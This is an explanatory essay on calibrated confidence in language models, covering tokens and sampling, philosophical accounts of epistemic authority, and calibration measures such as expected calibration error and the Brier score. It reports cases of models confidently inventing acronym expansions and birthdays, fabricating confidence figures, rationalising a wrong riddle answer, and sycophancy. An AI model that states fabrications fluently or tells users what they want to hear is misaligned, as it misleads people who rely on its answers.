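# Calibrated confidence and epistemic authority in language models

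## How a language model produces an answer and a confidence

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models, and many people now ask them factual questions. The answers are mostly plain, confident statements. They are often correct, but the tone tends to stay the same when they are wrong, and a reader who cannot check an answer has little else to judge it by. Readers who take the answer on trust are treating the model as an epistemic authority, a source that deserves belief on a subject because it is much better placed than they are to get it right. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to attach to each answer an estimate of how likely it is to be correct.

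In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three widely used systems "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. None of the systems searched the web. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers are wrong; the initials belong to the Production Guild of Great Britain, among others. Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination.

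In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used a prompt from earlier work that asks for a best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. If the same question had come with a prompt like this, GPT-5 might have replied, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth, about 60% sure."

The expansion is no less wrong than before, but the reader now has a warning, and a warning with a size. Four chances in ten remain for something else. Whether that is too many depends on the use: as Kalai and colleagues remark, a made-up acronym costs less than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Software can act on the number too. In *Confidence Bench*, a test of the confidence that models report, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a wrong answer with low confidence may still be useful, because a system can then pass the question to a stronger model, decline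 to answer, call in a person or spend more computation. The number is also open to a check over many questions. One wrong answer at 60% refutes nothing, since forty in a hundred such answers ought to be wrong, but a tally of several hundred would show whether 60% means 60%. (Agreement of this sort between confidence and frequency goes by the name of calibration.)

The reply doesn't show how the model arrived at 60%. If the model had no information about PGGB, 60% is far too high, and the model made up the figure just as it made up the answer before it. A stated confidence can justify the trust that a plain answer invites only if it matches how often such answers are right and depends on the basis for the particular answer.

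### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A model does not handle text letter by letter. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint by the same four authors, give the example of the word DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as D/EEP/SEE/K. From the tokens so far, the context, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

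$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the model's operator can set. The program picks one token, adds it to the context and computes the scores again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a primer for researchers, describes all of generation as this loop. The loop stops when the program picks an end-of-text token or the answer reaches a maximum length.

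The output depends on how the program picks each token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a greedy decoder always takes the most probable token. A sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it sometimes picks a less probable one. Temperature sets how often this happens. Suppose there are three candidates, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the top candidate gets about 67% of the probability, at 0.5 it gets 87%, and at 2 it gets 51%. Near zero it gets nearly all of the probability, and the output becomes repeatable. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) adds that even at a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, drawing a very improbable token can spoil a text, which is why some decoding methods exclude the least probable tokens before drawing.

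The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 make an answer with a probability of about 0.68. This is how likely the model is to produce those words after that question. Much of the difficulty with confidence arises because it is not the probability that the answer is true.

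### What training contributes

The scores come from the model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, which developers adjust in training. Pretraining, the first stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI. With text, the model learns to predict the next token, and the further its prediction is from the actual token, the larger the correction to the weights. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

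Pretraining rewards plausible text. Plausible text is often correct, because spelling and grammar follow recurring patterns and the training text repeats the capitals of countries many times. A little-known person's birthday follows no pattern and may occur once, in an obituary, or never. A base model that has to complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" will still tend to produce a date, because dates usually follow such words. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language. They reject the explanation that producing one word at a time causes the errors by committing the model to an opening it cannot complete truthfully, and point out that people also utter one word at a time.

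Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. These rewards and penalties can be based on human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and computer code, on a check of whether the result is correct. After post-training, a model normally answers questions and gives a probability when asked for one.

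Some models, called reasoning models, also learn in training to write out intermediate steps, a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps help because they enter the context, where every later token can depend on them. For example, Kalai and colleagues report that in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted 2 or 3 Ds in DEEPSEEK, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted 1. Spelling it out gave the model the individual letters, which the word's original tokens had obscured. Writing out steps doesn't help in the same way when the model lacks a fact. DeepSeek's reasoning mode was on when it produced "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

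A finished product such as ChatGPT adds other parts around the model, including web access. When its software finds a page, it can place the text in the context, and that text then influences the next tokens just as the question does.

### Four bases of an answer

The basis of an answer is whatever produced it, which may be remembered training text, a retrieved document, worked reasoning or a guess. All four can produce the same sentence. For example, a model may reproduce "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden" from the many biographies of the Pippi Longstocking author in its training text, or copy it from an encyclopedia entry retrieved by a search. A reasoning model may derive it from two other facts, that Lindgren came from Vimmerby and that Vimmerby is in Sweden. Or a model may guess it from the Swedish sound of her name, without using any other information about her.

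Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the Lindgren example to separate exact recall from guesswork and from heuristics, which are shallow rules such as inferring a country from a name. Among the four bases, a heuristic counts as a guess, though one with better odds than chance. Correctness alone does not show what an answer is based on, so they used other tests on three models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They counted a completion as guesswork unless it appeared among the model's top three candidates under at least five paraphrases of the query. To detect heuristics, they asked about invented people. No training text holds facts about these people, so a consistent answer about where one comes from must rest on the name or the phrasing. Exact recall required a correct and consistent answer, no such cue, and a fact popular enough,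 by Wikipedia page views, for the model to have memorised it.

The same paper then examined 1,209 correct completions that earlier researchers had treated as cases of recall. It classed 510 of them as likely to rest on heuristics and 365 as unlikely to be memorised facts. The cases differed inside the network, where middle layers mattered most for exact recall and late layers for guesses and heuristics. The models are small and old, so these proportions are weak evidence about current systems. With any model, though, a user of a chat product sees only the sentence, which doesn't show whether the model recalled the fact, guessed it or used a heuristic.

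It matters more because the bases fail in different ways. The rule about names works for Lindgren but fails for the child of Swedish emigrants in Minnesota, and the model gives both answers equally fluently. Remembered text may repeat an error from the training data, a retrieved page may be out of date, and a derivation can fail at a single step.

The reasons a model prints do not establish which basis it used for its answer, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning first answered "sugar cube" and then matched every line of the riddle to a sugar cube, explaining that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly settling on a coffee bean, but its remark dismissing the pencil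 and the candle makes little sense.

Some questions limit how a model can arrive at an answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote the 200 multiple-choice questions in their benchmark with this in mind. One asks for the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, which requires verbatim memory or access to the book. Another asks the model to take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round the result, which requires calculation (the answer is 85). A third asks what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026, which a model without access to the scene can only guess.

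### Where confidence can be found

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) lists three places to look for a model's confidence: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the agreement among repeated answers, and the confidence the model states on request.

A model's confidence in an answer can be read from the token probabilities it computes while generating that answer, though most deployed systems do not disclose them. These probabilities depend on all the text before the answer. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models constant and measured their token probabilities with different preceding text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

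Anyone can check how much a model's answers vary by asking the same question several times. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, instructing it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Each reply looks like a remembered fact, and only the disagreement among them reveals that the model was guessing. Greedy decoding would have hidden that disagreement by producing the same date every time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model that has learned a common error can repeat it every time.

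Stated confidence is the number or phrase that a model produces when the prompt asks how sure it is, like the 60% in the imagined reply about PGGB. Getting it requires no access to the inside of the model and no repeated runs, so it is popular with researchers who study commercial systems. It can reflect the lack of any basis for an answer. On unanswerable questions such as the one about the kiosk, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that high-performing models tended to fall back on 25%, the chance level for four options, though they acknowledge that such numbers may partly reflect the framing of the prompt or a readiness to follow instructions. The model generates its stated confidence in the same loop as the answer, one token at a time. "60" therefore had its own probability, as did alternatives such as "70" and "90", and with sampling switched on, a second run might have produced one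 of those.

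## What epistemic authority is and whether a language model can have it

A confidence figure such as 60% helps a reader decide how far to believe an answer. People make the same decision about doctors, teachers and strangers who give directions, and philosophers have tried to define the kind of person whose word deserves special weight. The handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) surveys their proposals. It belongs to social epistemology, the study of how people depend on one another for knowledge.

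The definitions treat epistemic authority as relative to a person, a domain, a time and an epistemic good, which may be true belief, knowledge or understanding. A virologist is not an authority on plumbing, and she may know more facts than a colleague but understand them less well. Her authority can also lapse. Jäger uses an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski in which a sensible doctor one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating her as an authority.

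Where the definitions differ is in what has to hold between A and S:

- Perceived superiority: S believes that A is in a substantially better position than S to obtain G.
- Actual superiority: A is in a substantially better position, whatever S believes.
- Recognised superiority: S believes that A is in a substantially better position, and the belief is true.
- Functional authority: S truly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach S's goals in the domain, and A has this ability because of A's better position.

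Suppose a father wants to know whether a vaccine is safe for his daughter, and he asks his neighbour, who he thinks is a retired virologist. She is actually a retired bookkeeper and knows less about vaccines than he does, so her superiority is only perceived. Now suppose she is a virologist but he thinks she is a bookkeeper. Her superiority is actual, but it doesn't help him because he won't think to ask her. Once he hears about her career, he recognises her superiority. She may still be useless to him, for instance if she refuses to discuss her old job or can explain vaccines only in technical terms. She meets the functional definition when she can and will give him an answer he can use.

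Jäger prefers the definitions that require actual superiority, because if being perceived as superior were enough, any charlatan with followers would be an authority. Jennifer Lackey has raised this problem with the example of people whose thinking has been shaped by terrorists or white supremacists, and who choose their authorities accordingly. Under the definitions Jäger prefers, the leaders of such groups are not authorities, but he concedes that this doesn't help the people who choose them.

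The need for recognition also stops authority from passing down a chain. If a program is far better at diagnosis than a doctor, and the doctor is far better than her patient, the program is also far better than the patient. But it is not a recognised authority for the patient, who may never have heard of it.

### How large a lead, and over whom

A's lead over S has to be substantial. Jäger notes that a source that is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for a hearer who is right 78% of the time alone. Too large a lead can also cause trouble, because S may be unable to follow what A says. How large the lead should be depends on the domain, what S wants and what is at stake.

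Unlike accuracy, authority depends on the hearer. A model that answers 80% of a set of legal questions correctly could be an authority for a tenant who would get 40% of them right. It would not be one for a lawyer who would get 78%, and a lawyer who would get 95% should trust herself over the model. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 80% indicates only how reliable the model is, so readers still have to compare that with their own reliability.

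It is also harder to identify the domains in which a language model has authority. A virologist's competence roughly follows the boundaries of a subject, so the father can tell from her job title what to ask her about. A model's competence depends on other things, such as how often a fact occurred in its training text. It may give Einstein's birthday correctly and get Adam Kalai's wrong. "Birthdays" is therefore too coarse a domain for deciding whether the model has authority, and the reader cannot see where the finer domain ends. If the model's confidence score dropped at that boundary, the reader could use it to judge what to ask the model, as the father uses the job title.

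Recognised superiority requires only a true belief that the other party is superior, even if that belief is poorly founded. A reader who believes every fluent answer is right about the model's superiority whenever the model happens to be superior, but only by luck. Jäger treats the question of how people who lack authority can rationally identify those who have it as separate. Confidence estimates bear mostly on that question.

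### Expert authority and asserter authority

An authority need not be an expert. Jäger cites Alvin Goldman's definition, on which an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and a very substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms. This definition does not depend on any particular hearer. In an example from Michel Croce, a grandmother who explains to her grandchild how fish breathe is an authority for the child, even though she knows little ichthyology. A distinguished ichthyologist who cannot or will not explain anything to the child is an expert but does not meet the functional definition of an authority. The virologist next door has expert authority, since her answers draw on systematic knowledge of a field.

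Ordinary statements involve a smaller claim to authority. In a 1986 passage that Jäger quotes, Michael Welbourne wrote that anyone who tells another person something "assumes the mantle of authority" to that extent, and that anyone who believes the speaker defers to that authority. Jäger calls this asserter authority. It can cover a single statement and requires no expertise. For example, a friend who phones from abroad to say that the sun is shining has only the advantage of being there.

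A model can produce a sentence of the same form without either kind of backing. A model asked about the colour of the kiosk in Madrid lacks the caller's advantage of position, and no field of study would supply the answer. It can still write "The kiosk was green", the same sentence a passer-by who had just looked might use.

Philosophers disagree about what a speaker claims by asserting something. On an evidential view, an assertion is evidence, and the hearer may believe it to the extent that such statements from such a speaker tend to be true. On the assurance view, a speaker who tells somebody something vouches for it. Edward Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker, and Richard Moran describes it as an assurance of truth, which the speaker could make explicit by adding "Take my word for it!" The speaker takes responsibility for checking the claim, and the hearer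 may refer any challenge to the speaker. If a pharmacist tells a customer that two drugs are safe together and the customer's sister objects, the customer can reply, "Ask the pharmacist." Jäger calls accounts of this type controversial. He also reports Arnon Keren's intermediate position, that telling is both an assurance and evidence.

DeepSeek's unhedged answer that PGGB stands for "Perfect Guard Group Buy" is assessed differently under the two views. As evidence, it is only as reliable as the record of similar answers, and its tone misleads only if readers take it as a sign of a better record than the model has. A warning of "about 60% sure" could correct that. As an assurance, the answer has the form of an invitation to trust, but it is hard to say who issues the invitation. DeepSeek's staff did not write the sentence and had presumably never seen it, and the model cannot answer for it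 as the pharmacist answers for her advice. If the chat window also carries a notice that users should check important facts, the reader is still responsible for the checking that the answer seems to make unnecessary.

A stated confidence such as "about 60% sure" comes from the same source as the claim it qualifies, so the reader needs some reason to believe it too.

### Reliability without belief

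According to the usual argument against machine authority, language models cannot be authorities because they have no beliefs. On this view, an authority in a domain must know or understand much more about it than a novice does, and knowledge and understanding require beliefs.

Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) sets out this argument and Rico Hauswald's response to it from earlier that year. Hauswald pointed to structural similarities between a user's relationship with a model and a novice's relationship with a human authority. He saw three ways of dealing with them: deny that models are authorities, grant that models have beliefs or similar states, or change the definition of authority. He chose the third. In his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as indicators of truth that are strong enough for the user to adopt the attitude they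 suggest. The outputs are suitable indicators if they are reliably related to the truth, whether or not the model has beliefs. Bell's *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a master's thesis on the method of such debates, adds that Hauswald reached this definition by examining what people defer to and finding cases other than AI in which the thing they defer to has no beliefs or does not testify.

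Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems may well meet Jäger's functional definition. Some already give reliable advice in expert roles such as medical diagnosis and financial risk analysis. In certain applications they produce fewer false positives and false negatives than people do. They find patterns in large datasets that no person could find, so the gap between system and user resembles the gap between expert and layperson. Their reasoning is often opaque to outsiders, as an expert's can be. One objection is that these systems lack beliefs and communicative intentions. Lange replies that they so plainly seem to serve as authorities that we have reason to reject definitions that require beliefs.

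This reply is only as strong as the impression it starts from. Someone who regards a scan-reading program as a very good instrument can accept everything on the list and still not call the program an authority. But perhaps it matters little whether we use that word. Jäger notes that people also attribute authority to theories, traditions and instruments, although he thinks the authority of people is arguably more fundamental, because people produce the others.

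A bigger worry is that the argument may not extend to chat models. It works best for systems with a narrow task and a measured record, whereas a chat model responds to whatever anyone types. Lange claims authority only for some systems, and notes that reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change a language model's answer. He also holds that people should defer to a system only if, among other conditions, the question falls within its validated domain.

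The functional definition also requires readiness to help, which Lange explains as willingness. Post-training gives a model a steady tendency to answer, which may be close enough. But that tendency can work against the user. Bell mentions that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they would like to hear, affects whether relying on its answers is justified. A source that shifts its answers towards the user's opinion is not helping the user find the truth.

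Human authorities hesitate, express doubt and give reasons that others can inspect for mistakes. Lange argues that artificial authorities lack such failure markers, so their users may find it nearly impossible to recognise when something has gone wrong. If a model is right nine times in ten and gives no such marker, its one wrong answer looks like the nine right ones. Mizrahi quotes a two-part test from He and Yang (2025). A belief based on an artificial statement is justified, absent reasons to the contrary, if the statement's source robustly shows both an artificial propensity to veracity and an artificial propensity to cautiousness. On a natural reading, a cautious source holds back when it is likely to be wrong. A confidence estimate can be used to decide when to hold back, if it is low for the wrong answer and high for the other nine.

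### Understanding and intellectual virtue

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that accuracy cannot make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which evaluates knowers by their intellectual abilities and character, and hold that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems do not have and intellectual abilities that they do not manifest. They therefore oppose the idea that people have a duty to rely on a system's predictions just because the system is highly accurate. In a notice headed *New Publication*, the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine summarises the paper as also concluding that large language models cannot be experts and can hold at most a weak authority in certain contexts.

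Ferrario and colleagues hold that a person and an AI system can have full authority together. When a person successfully appropriates the system, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. A plausible example would be a radiologist who knows which scans her software misreads and overrules it on those.

The best reply is that epistemic authority does not require expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026) make this point in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* against another critic, Boisseau, who had attacked the comparison between AI and human experts. They argue that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust. Croce's example of the grandmother supports their argument, since the child can learn from her even though she is not an expert. But she does understand something about fish, so the example leaves open whether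 a source with no understanding could also be an authority.

Whether a model can be an epistemic authority depends largely on whether the reader wants a correct answer or understanding. Somebody who only wants to know what PGGB stands for can rely on a source with a good record on acronyms, whether or not it understands them. Somebody who wants to understand why a treatment works needs reasons and a sense of their weight. A model's fluency is a hazard here because it can make a wrong answer seem well supported, as in the riddle where it explained how every line fit the wrong answer, "sugar cube". But Jäger allows for "Socratic authorities", who may not know the answer themselves but help other people understand by introducing new reasons and showing how the old ones fit together. A model might do this for some readers, and a confidence figure for its final answer would then matter little.

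The hybrid is weaker for laypeople, who most need an authority. The radiologist can correct her software because she could have read the scan herself, but a layperson alone with a chat window doesn't have the skill to correct the model.

### Who answers for a false statement

Mizrahi offers two arguments of his own against machine authority. One is that if language models are "bullshit machines", they do not deserve the respect due to an authority. Since Harry Frankfurt, philosophers have used "bullshit" to mean talk produced without concern for whether it is true. In the title of a response in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, the journal that published Mizrahi's article, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. The question is fair, since a clock has no concern for the truth either and is usually right. Indifference is a bad sign in a human speaker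 because people who don't care about the truth tend to get it wrong, but we can measure a model's error rate directly.

Mizrahi's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that models should not have the status of authorities if they cannot take responsibility for their outputs and nobody can hold them to account. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) provide the theory this argument needs, which they take from the philosopher Robert Brandom. On Brandom's account, asserting is an action, and whoever asserts something commits to defending it with reasons and accepting what follows from it. A person who claims that an object is made wholly of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made wholly of aluminium. Brandom contrasts this with a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces, "The house is on fire", but has no intention of grabbing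 a favourite toy and running. The child fails to make the commitment because they don't grasp what the words commit a speaker to.

Only someone whom others can hold responsible can make this sort of commitment. Most writers on the ethics of AI agree that machines cannot bear moral responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady's explanation is that remorse and punishment have no clear meaning for a thing without an expressive face and body, but they stress that their argument works with any explanation. It follows that machines do not assert or testify, and that their "assertions" give nobody a reason to believe anything unless one or more people accept responsibility for them.

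The demand for a responsible person comes from ordinary scientific practice. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, recalls John Hardwig's argument that when researchers divide up the work, no individual has the full justification for the joint result. Much of what they know ultimately depends on one another's trustworthiness.

Instruments are a counterexample. A thermometer does not assert that a child has a fever, and nobody can hold it responsible, but its reading is a reason to think the child has one. The reading is still a reason if the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, as long as the thermometer has been accurate so far. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the parent who acts on the reading accepts responsibility for it. That seems right, but it makes their condition easy to meet. Any reader who uses a model's answer can accept responsibility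 for it in the same way, although the reader then has nobody else to hold responsible.

Accountability helps a hearer in two ways. First, it is a sign of reliability, because speakers who fear blame or exclusion are more likely to be careful. A measured error rate can be used instead for this purpose. Second, accountability gives the hearer someone who has to explain a mistake, correct it or compensate for it, and an error rate can't replace that. The accountability objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a model's answers as assurances, but they can still count as evidence.

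### What a confidence estimate would have to supply

Bell doubts that redefining authority does much to answer the practical questions. His alternative is to model AI systems as if they were human testifiers, wherever the likeness is relevant, without holding that they are testifiers. One of the questions he takes from Hauswald is how a layperson should choose between AI systems that disagree, as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek did about PGGB. To call all three authorities, or none, would not help the reader choose. Confidence estimates might, but what they would have to supply depends on the account of authority:

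- If perceived superiority is enough, an estimate only has to impress the reader. An invented 95% would do as well as an accurate one, which is a good reason to reject the definition.
- If authority is actual superiority, the model has to be right much more often than the reader on the kind of question at hand. An estimate can report this reliability but cannot create it, and says nothing about the reader's own.
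- Recognised superiority requires, in practice, a way for the reader to tell when the model is ahead. The estimate has to differ between right and wrong answers, match the frequency of right ones, and reach the reader in a form that the reader understands. For functional authority, the model must also be ready to decline or warn when it cannot help.
- For Hauswald and Lange, reliability carries most of the weight. An estimate would show how strong an indicator a particular output is, and could serve as the missing failure marker.
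- Under the account of Ferrario and colleagues, no estimate can supply understanding or intellectual virtue. It could tell the human half of a hybrid when to rely on the system and when to take over.
- For Mizrahi, for Sparrow and Flenady and on the assurance view, somebody has to stand behind the statement, and no estimate can do that. A company willing to do it could use calibrated estimates much as an insurer uses claim rates, to work out what its guarantee would cost.

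## What calibration means and how it is measured

A model's confidence is calibrated if it agrees with how often the model is right. Of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 80%, 80% are correct, and of those to which it gives 30%, only 30% are. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image and document classifiers, define perfect calibration in a way that amounts to this:

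$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

The vertical bar means "given that". To check the condition at 80%, one takes only the answers with 80% confidence and calculates what share are correct. That share depends on the questions as well as the model. A model may be calibrated on capital cities but far too confident about acronyms, so calling a model calibrated means little without naming the questions. A single answer cannot be calibrated, since it is either right or wrong.

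Three imaginary models will serve as examples. Each answers the same number of questions, 100, and gets 70 right.

- A gives a confidence of 70% every time.
- B gives 90% on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, of which it gets 16 right.
- C gives 95% every time.

A is calibrated, because 70% of its answers are right. B is also calibrated, because it got 54 out of 60 (90%) and 16 out of 40 (40%) right. C is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

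A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. A has one point on the diagonal, at 70%, and B has two, at 40% and 90%. C's only point lies 25 percentage points below the diagonal. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a point based on three answers looks the same as one based on three thousand. They therefore print a histogram of the confidences above the diagram.

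### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $n$ is the number of answers overall. For the three models:

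- A: $|0.70 - 0.70| = 0$
- B: $0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.40 - 0.40| = 0$
- C: $|0.70 - 0.95| = 0.25$

These models use only one or two confidence values, so each value forms its own group. Token probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1, so researchers usually divide the scale into bins of equal width, often 10 or 15. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also mention the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between average confidence and accuracy in any bin.

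### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed another measure in 1950, for weather forecasts. It needs no groups. Each answer has an outcome $y$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A's 70 right answers each contribute $0.3^2$ and its 30 wrong ones $0.7^2$, and the others work in the same way:

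- A: $(70 \times 0.09 + 30 \times 0.49)/100 = 0.21$
- B: $(54 \times 0.01 + 6 \times 0.81 + 16 \times 0.36 + 24 \times 0.16)/100 = 0.15$
- C: $(70 \times 0.0025 + 30 \times 0.9025)/100 = 0.2725$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has a probability $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$. The expected score is then

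$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The model's report does not affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only if $p = q$, so any other report makes the expected score worse.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules don't reward a model for reporting its true chance of being right. If the score were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than the squared difference, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.42 if it reported 70% and 0.30 if it reported 100%. Lower scores are better, so training on this rule would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

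### What a Brier score mixes together

In 1973 Allan Murphy, also a meteorologist, showed that the Brier score is the sum of three parts. Let $p_k$ be a confidence value that the model uses, $a_k$ its accuracy at that value, and $a$ its accuracy overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

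Murphy's decomposition splits the Brier score into uncertainty, miscalibration and resolution. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and is greatest at 50%. Miscalibration is similar to expected calibration error (ECE), but with the gaps between confidence and accuracy squared. Murphy called it reliability, which is confusing because a high value is bad. Resolution is how much accuracy differs between confidence values, and higher resolution lowers the score.

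All three models have an uncertainty of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. B's resolution is $0.6 \times (0.9-0.7)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.4-0.7)^2 = 0.06$, and C's miscalibration is $(0.95-0.70)^2 = 0.0625$.

| Model | ECE | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2725 |

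A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reader distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because every answer is marked 70%. Anyone who knew A's overall accuracy could assign that number without looking at the question. B has the same overall accuracy, but its reader can accept the 60 answers marked 90% with some assurance and check the other 40.

B's advantage over A therefore comes entirely from better resolution, though a better Brier score is easily mistaken for better calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues interpret their scores this way, even though their baseline, a random guesser, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.1875.

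Accuracy can distort the comparison too. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that the open model LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, about 0.42, but nearly its best non-English Brier score, about 0.196. The paper links this to a collapse in the model's ability to do the task in Chinese, and advises against interpreting calibration measures where accuracy is at or below chance. Murphy's formula shows how the two figures can occur together. A model that got 2 answers in 100 right and always gave 44% confidence would have an ECE of 0.42. Its miscalibration would be 0.176, but its uncertainty would be only 0.02 because it would hardly ever be right. Its Brier score would be the sum of the two, 0.196.

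### Where ECE goes wrong

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and A's perfect ECE is an extreme case. Suppose a model gets 96 of 100 answers right and states 95% confidence every time. Its ECE is 0.01, though it is as confident in its four wrong answers as in the rest. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. The problem grows as models improve on a benchmark.

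Binning can also hide errors. Suppose another model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. It states 60% confidence on 50 questions and gets 40 right, and it states 80% on the other 50 and gets 30 right, so it is more confident where it does worse. With ten bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 20 points in each, and ECE is 0.20. With two bins, both groups fall into the upper one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, and ECE is 0. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a version of ECE with squared gaps, that calibration within bins is a weaker condition than calibration at every confidence value.

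Narrower bins would expose such errors, but they hold fewer answers, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence on each of ten questions, it will get exactly eight right about 30% of the time, and the average gap will be almost 10 percentage points. With a thousand questions, the average gap is about 1 point. Since ECE ignores the direction of each gap, chance gaps add up instead of cancelling, and a small sample tends to make a well-calibrated model look worse than it is. According to the same paper, this bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

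*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affects expected calibration error (ECE) by drawing 100 random subsets at each of several sizes from WinoBias, a set of 771 items for testing gender bias. ECE averaged 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.038 for subsets of 50 items, and 0.240 with a standard deviation of 0.008 for subsets of 500. The larger subsets overlap heavily, so 0.008 understates how much fresh samples of 500 would vary. A difference of 0.03 in ECE between two models means little if each has answered only 50 questions.

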